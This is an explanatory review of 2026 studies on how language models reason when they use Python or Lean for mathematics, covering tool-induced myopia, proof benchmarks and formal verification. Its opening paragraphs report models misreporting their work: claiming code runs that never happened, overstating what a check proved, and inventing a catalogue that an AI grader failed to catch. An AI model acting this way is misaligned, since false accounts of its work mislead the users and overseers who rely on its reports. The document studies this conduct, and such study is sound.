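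Studies from the second half of 2026 still find models claiming computer runs that never happened. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched the answers of eight model configurations for phrases that claim a completed run. The search flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed that the run in ten of them had never happened. The true number could be higher, because the search would miss unusual wording. The count can't be turned into a rate for any particular model.

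Coding agents seem to exaggerate what an action proved more often than they misreport whether it happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted about 340 false or unsupported claims from agents' reports. In 3.8% of them, the agent misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In another 16.5%, the agent cited a real edit or check as proof of something it didn't establish. One agent ran a code checker called Biome and reported "All clean", although the output it had kept showed only that the check had run. A model can do the same in mathematics if it tests a formula on ten cases and reports that it has verified the formula.

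People and graders who read only the final report can't tell that a model misused its tools. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to analyse two historical texts. It reported that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 statements from one text and 14 from the other. The code it ran contained no such catalogue, only 21 scores that the model had assigned by hand. A language model that graded the report gave it full marks on every criterion. The grader would have had to compare the report with the code to discover that the catalogue was made up.

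## Is the reasoning sound when code supplies the answer?

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. A model that tests only those 40 values in Python will get no counterexample and may answer that the formula always gives a prime. But at n = 40 the formula gives 40·41 + 41 = 41·41 = 1,681, which is not prime.

The 40 tests do prove that the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. A search through all the cases of a finite problem is a proof, as long as the program is right and leaves nothing out. Some famous theorems depend on such a search. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to a finite set of configurations, which a computer then checked. A claim about infinitely many numbers, however, needs a general argument.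 For example, n² + n + 41 is always odd, because n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

A short argument can sometimes turn a computer search into a proof. One olympiad problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out a few cases by algebra and had Python try the rest up to some limit. It found the three correct sets, which start at 1, 2 and 6, and wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". A bound on the smallest number in the set, n, would let it prove this. The single product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20, while the other two add up to at least 2n² + 6n. They can only be equal if n² − 3n − 20 ≤ 0, which rules out every n above 6. That leaves six values of n with 45 arrangements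 each, so a program can complete the proof by checking 270 cases.

This solution comes from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, who also show Claude Opus 4 exploring a problem about sets of n points. The model's results for n = 2, 3 and 4 matched the correct formula, 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n. But three values are weak evidence, because (n − 2)² also gives 0, 1 and 4. The two formulas first differ at n = 5, where they give 11 and 9.

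### Seven models with and without Python

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this behaviour tool-induced myopia. A model with a tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, even when it calls the tool correctly and the tool works. Using Python to evaluate a determinant doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the derivation.

To measure the effect, the researchers collected 1,679 contest problems, mostly from Omni-MATH. GPT-5 selected them as problems where Python is useful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 40, and both agreed with about three-quarters of GPT-5's selections. They used 1,000 problems to test seven models with and without a code interpreter, and kept the rest for training.

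Their first measure is the share of correct final answers. The other three measure the reasoning, and only in solutions with a correct answer:

- For the win rate, GPT-5 compares a model's two solutions to the same problem. It scores each for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra, and the solution with the lower error score wins.
- The miss rate is the number of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, divided by the number of steps in the reference solution.
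- Step accuracy comes from a small Qwen model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps, which scores a solution step by step without seeing a reference.

In this table, the arrows run from the bare model to the model with Python:

| Model | Correct answers | Bare solution preferred | Miss rate | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 58.6% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 93.0% → 88.9% |
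| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 54.4% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 88.6% → 85.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 49.0% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 73.6% → 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 56.0% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 57.5% → 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 52.7% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 65.0% → 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 54.6% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 81.5% → 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 41.3% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 77.9% → 57.8% |
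| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 52.4% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 76.7% → 71.1% |

On average, Python led to more correct answers but worse scores on all three measures of reasoning, though most of the changes in reasoning were small. The paper's abstract says that models without Python win up to 41.5% more often, a figure that comes from the ratio of 58.6 to 41.4 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini is also the only model that gave fewer correct answers with Python, by 1.3 points.

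For most models, the gap widened as the number of tool calls grew from 0–3 to 4–7 and 8–11. With Python, errors in nearly all the models shifted from arithmetic to faulty logic and assumptions. Strategy errors also became more common, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

Two of the researchers also read 70 solutions, ten from each model, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. In one problem, a "lame king" moves like a chess king but never straight up or down. It starts in a corner of a 7-by-7 board, and the task is to find how many cells it can visit without repeating one. o4-mini correctly answered 43, but its only argument that no path is longer was a "sharper" count that it never carried out. It had already noted that every move changes the column by one, which is enough for a proof. The king must alternate between odd and even columns, and the even columns have 21 cells,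 so it can visit at most 22 cells in odd columns, for a total of 43. A computer search is an acceptable way to find a path through 43 cells, since anyone can check the path.

The researchers picked the solutions that looked worst on their measures, so the 54.3% figure isn't an estimate for all solutions. They also didn't read a matching set of solutions written without Python, so the audit doesn't show how often models skip part of an argument when they don't have it.

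### Does Python make the reasoning worse?

Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, the two models that gained the most correct answers from Python, don't fit the conclusion well. GPT-5 preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with Python in 58.6% of comparisons and o4-mini's in 50.9%. Claude Opus 4 also used Python on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model. Yet in the audit, the human readers found more tool-induced myopia in these two models than in the Gemini models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report these results but don't explain why the win rates conflict with the audit.

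Some of the preferences could also be due to chance. GPT-4.1 solved only 246 problems without Python, so if both solutions had to be correct for a comparison, its 54.4% preference rate has a margin of error of at least six percentage points. On the same assumption, the preference is clear for only three models. It favours the solutions without Python for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, and those with Python for Claude Opus 4.

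GPT-5 chose the problems, took part in the test and judged the solutions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues showed it each pair of solutions in random order, which deals with bias from the order, but they didn't have people check a sample of its preferences. Models are still unreliable judges of proofs. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), three newer models sorted written proofs into correct, partial and seriously flawed, and agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. Mathematicians also find reasoning harder to judge than answers. In a check reported in *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty.

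Step accuracy doesn't depend on GPT-5's judgement, and it fell for six of the seven models. But it ranks GPT-4.1-mini highest and GPT-5 lowest, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such scorers have trouble with long solutions. They tested the scorer by deleting up to a fifth of the steps at random, and its verdicts on the full and shortened solutions mostly agreed. This shows the comparison is fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

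Fatahi Bayat and colleagues looked only at correct answers to separate reasoning from success, but this can also change which problems are counted. o4-mini solved 451 problems without Python and 644 with it. The additional problems are probably harder and may have longer reference solutions, which could raise the miss rate even if the reasoning were just as good. The win rate mostly avoids this effect because it compares two solutions to the same problem. Reporting the miss rate separately for problems that a model solved both with and without Python would address it.

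The miss rate also rises when a valid solution takes a different route from the reference, as the paper acknowledges. Even without Python, the models' correct solutions lacked an average of 46.2% of the reference steps. Much of that is probably due to different routes and shorter write-ups, so the 2.6-point increase with Python is hard to interpret.

Difficulty could also explain the link with the number of calls. A model stuck on a hard problem may call Python ten times and also write a poor solution, without the calls making the solution worse. Comparing solutions written with and without Python to the same problem controls for some of this, since a hard problem should affect both. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the miss rate and the length or complexity of the code, but they didn't control for difficulty. Setting random limits on the number of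 calls would be a better test.

The examples and the audit show convincingly that models sometimes present a search as if it were an argument. The evidence that Python makes their reasoning worse on average is much weaker, and it concerns models from 2025.

### Two attempted remedies

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways to improve GPT-4.1's reasoning with Python. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The second was direct preference optimization on pairs of solutions with the same results. One solution in each pair gave a mathematical argument, and the other was a version GPT-4.1 had rewritten to rely too much on its code.

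| GPT-4.1 with Python | Correct answers | Miss rate | Preferred to the untreated version | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| Extra sentence in the prompt | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The training did better than the prompt, but it gained only six more correct answers out of 1,000 problems, which could be chance. It made step accuracy worse in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' figures, although they write that it does not fully restore step-level correctness. The instructions for the rewritten solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so GPT-4.1 may have partly learned to avoid the wording rather than the shortcut.

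### Proofs need more than a correct answer

A missing argument matters little to someone who only wants a number, as long as the number is right, and the models gave about 55 more correct answers per 1,000 problems with Python. It matters far more in a proof, where the argument is the result, and in teaching, where a student is supposed to learn the method. It also matters to anyone who has to check the answer, because a search up to an arbitrary limit gives them no reason to rule out a counterexample beyond it.

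People leave gaps in proofs too. *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that checks students' written proofs, collected 137 such proofs. In 24 of them, every step was correct but the proof was incomplete, so checking each step separately would not have revealed the problem.

*IMProofBench* tests whether models can write complete proofs when they can run code. Its current version has 77 research-level problems, and the models can use Python, SageMath, a command line and web search. Each problem's author grades the solutions from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. Schmitt and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 fully solves 49% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%, with a standard error of about seven points. In an earlier version with 39 problems, GPT-5 did best, with 22%. The problems have changed, so the figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

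One of GPT-5's solutions shows how computed values can become part of a proof. The problem asks for the number of "stable graphs" of genus g with three edges, a kind of labelled network used in geometry. GPT-5 counted some cases in Python and derived from theory that the formula must be a cubic polynomial in g whose coefficients depend only on the remainder when g is divided by 6. Four values determine a cubic, so 24 values, four for each remainder, are enough to find the formula for every larger g. Without the theory, fitting a formula to these values would only have been a guess. GPT-5 also identified g = 2 as an exception, where the formula gives 3 but only two graphs exist. The problem's author gave the solution full marks.

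Correct answers are only a rough guide to proof quality. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on short follow-up questions, which accompanied 40 of the problems, and 49% for complete solutions over the whole test. Across models and problems, the correlation between follow-up scores and proof grades was 0.51. Schmitt and colleagues found that a flawed proof often contains just one false claim or unjustified assumption, which may be described as a "well-known result". The models almost never wrote that they were stuck.

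Schmitt and colleagues also compared GPT-5's results with different tools, but only on the follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 51.9% without tools, 50.3% with a code interpreter, 60.3% with web search and 50.4% with both. They suspect that GPT-5 treated mathematical problems as programming tasks when it could run code. Three other models, including GPT-5.2, gained between 9 and 15 points from the full set of tools. The comparison doesn't show whether code made the proofs better or worse, because it leaves them out.

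First Proof, a series of tests on unpublished research problems, also has experts grade complete proofs. In the second round, in June 2026, the best system got six or seven of ten problems essentially right, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Lauren Williams, a mathematician and one of the organizers, called the grading "a painful, thankless task". In the third round, in October, a blank answer scored zero and a wrong proof could score below zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the penalty reflects the work of reading an incorrect proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the system ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra seven. These results can't be compared directly with June's to measure progress, because both the problems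 and the scoring had changed.

### How a proof checker differs from a calculator

Running Python code produces a value, and the reader has to decide what it shows. A proof checker such as Lean takes a precisely stated claim and a proposed proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. Lean would accept a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n below 40 if the proof went through all 40 cases, but no number of successful tests would prove the claim for every n.

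Writing a proof in Lean can also expose a gap that its author has missed. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a 60-page argument that no 3-by-3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The argument needed a certain polynomial never to take a square value, but he had shown only the weaker claim that it was not the square of another polynomial. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, a square number. When he translated the argument into Lean, he had to state the missing claim as a separate assumption, and he saw he had never proved it.

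Lean can process a file whose proof is incomplete. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add a convenient claim as an axiom. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of 100 advanced problems, gives no credit for a proof that does either. By 29 October 2026, four systems had solved all 100. Vals AI does accept native_decide, a command that settles a claim by running compiled code. A reader then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel that checks ordinary Lean proofs.

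Lean also doesn't check whether the formal claim means what its author intended. Fukui gives an example from an early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function is zero. The function has no value at s = 1, but Lean assigns it one there for convenience. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. The value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes s = 1.

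On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, written in more than 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. Others could confirm it quickly because experts had already settled the statement. Within about a day, several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof. These checks established that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to work out a readable explanation of why. Alpöge himself wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

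Lean's feedback may also encourage better reasoning than Python's, because Lean rejects an incomplete argument even when the conclusion is true. *FormalProofBench* (2026) found that models that ran more Lean code tended to prove somewhat more theorems, whereas in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' study, solutions with more Python calls tended to have weaker reasoning. But the first result compares different models and the second compares solutions by the same model, so the contrast is only weak evidence that Lean's feedback is better.

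The Ramanujan Challenge asked for proofs of formulas for constants such as π. Checking such a formula to many digits doesn't prove it. Sorani and colleagues found that the written proof was correct in 6% of submissions that relied on numerical checks, 52% of those with symbolic algebra and 38% of those with formal verification. Participants chose their own tools, so these differences may reflect who used each tool. None of the code without Lean amounted to a complete proof, but experts judged the code correct in 58% of the Lean submissions without placeholders or added axioms.
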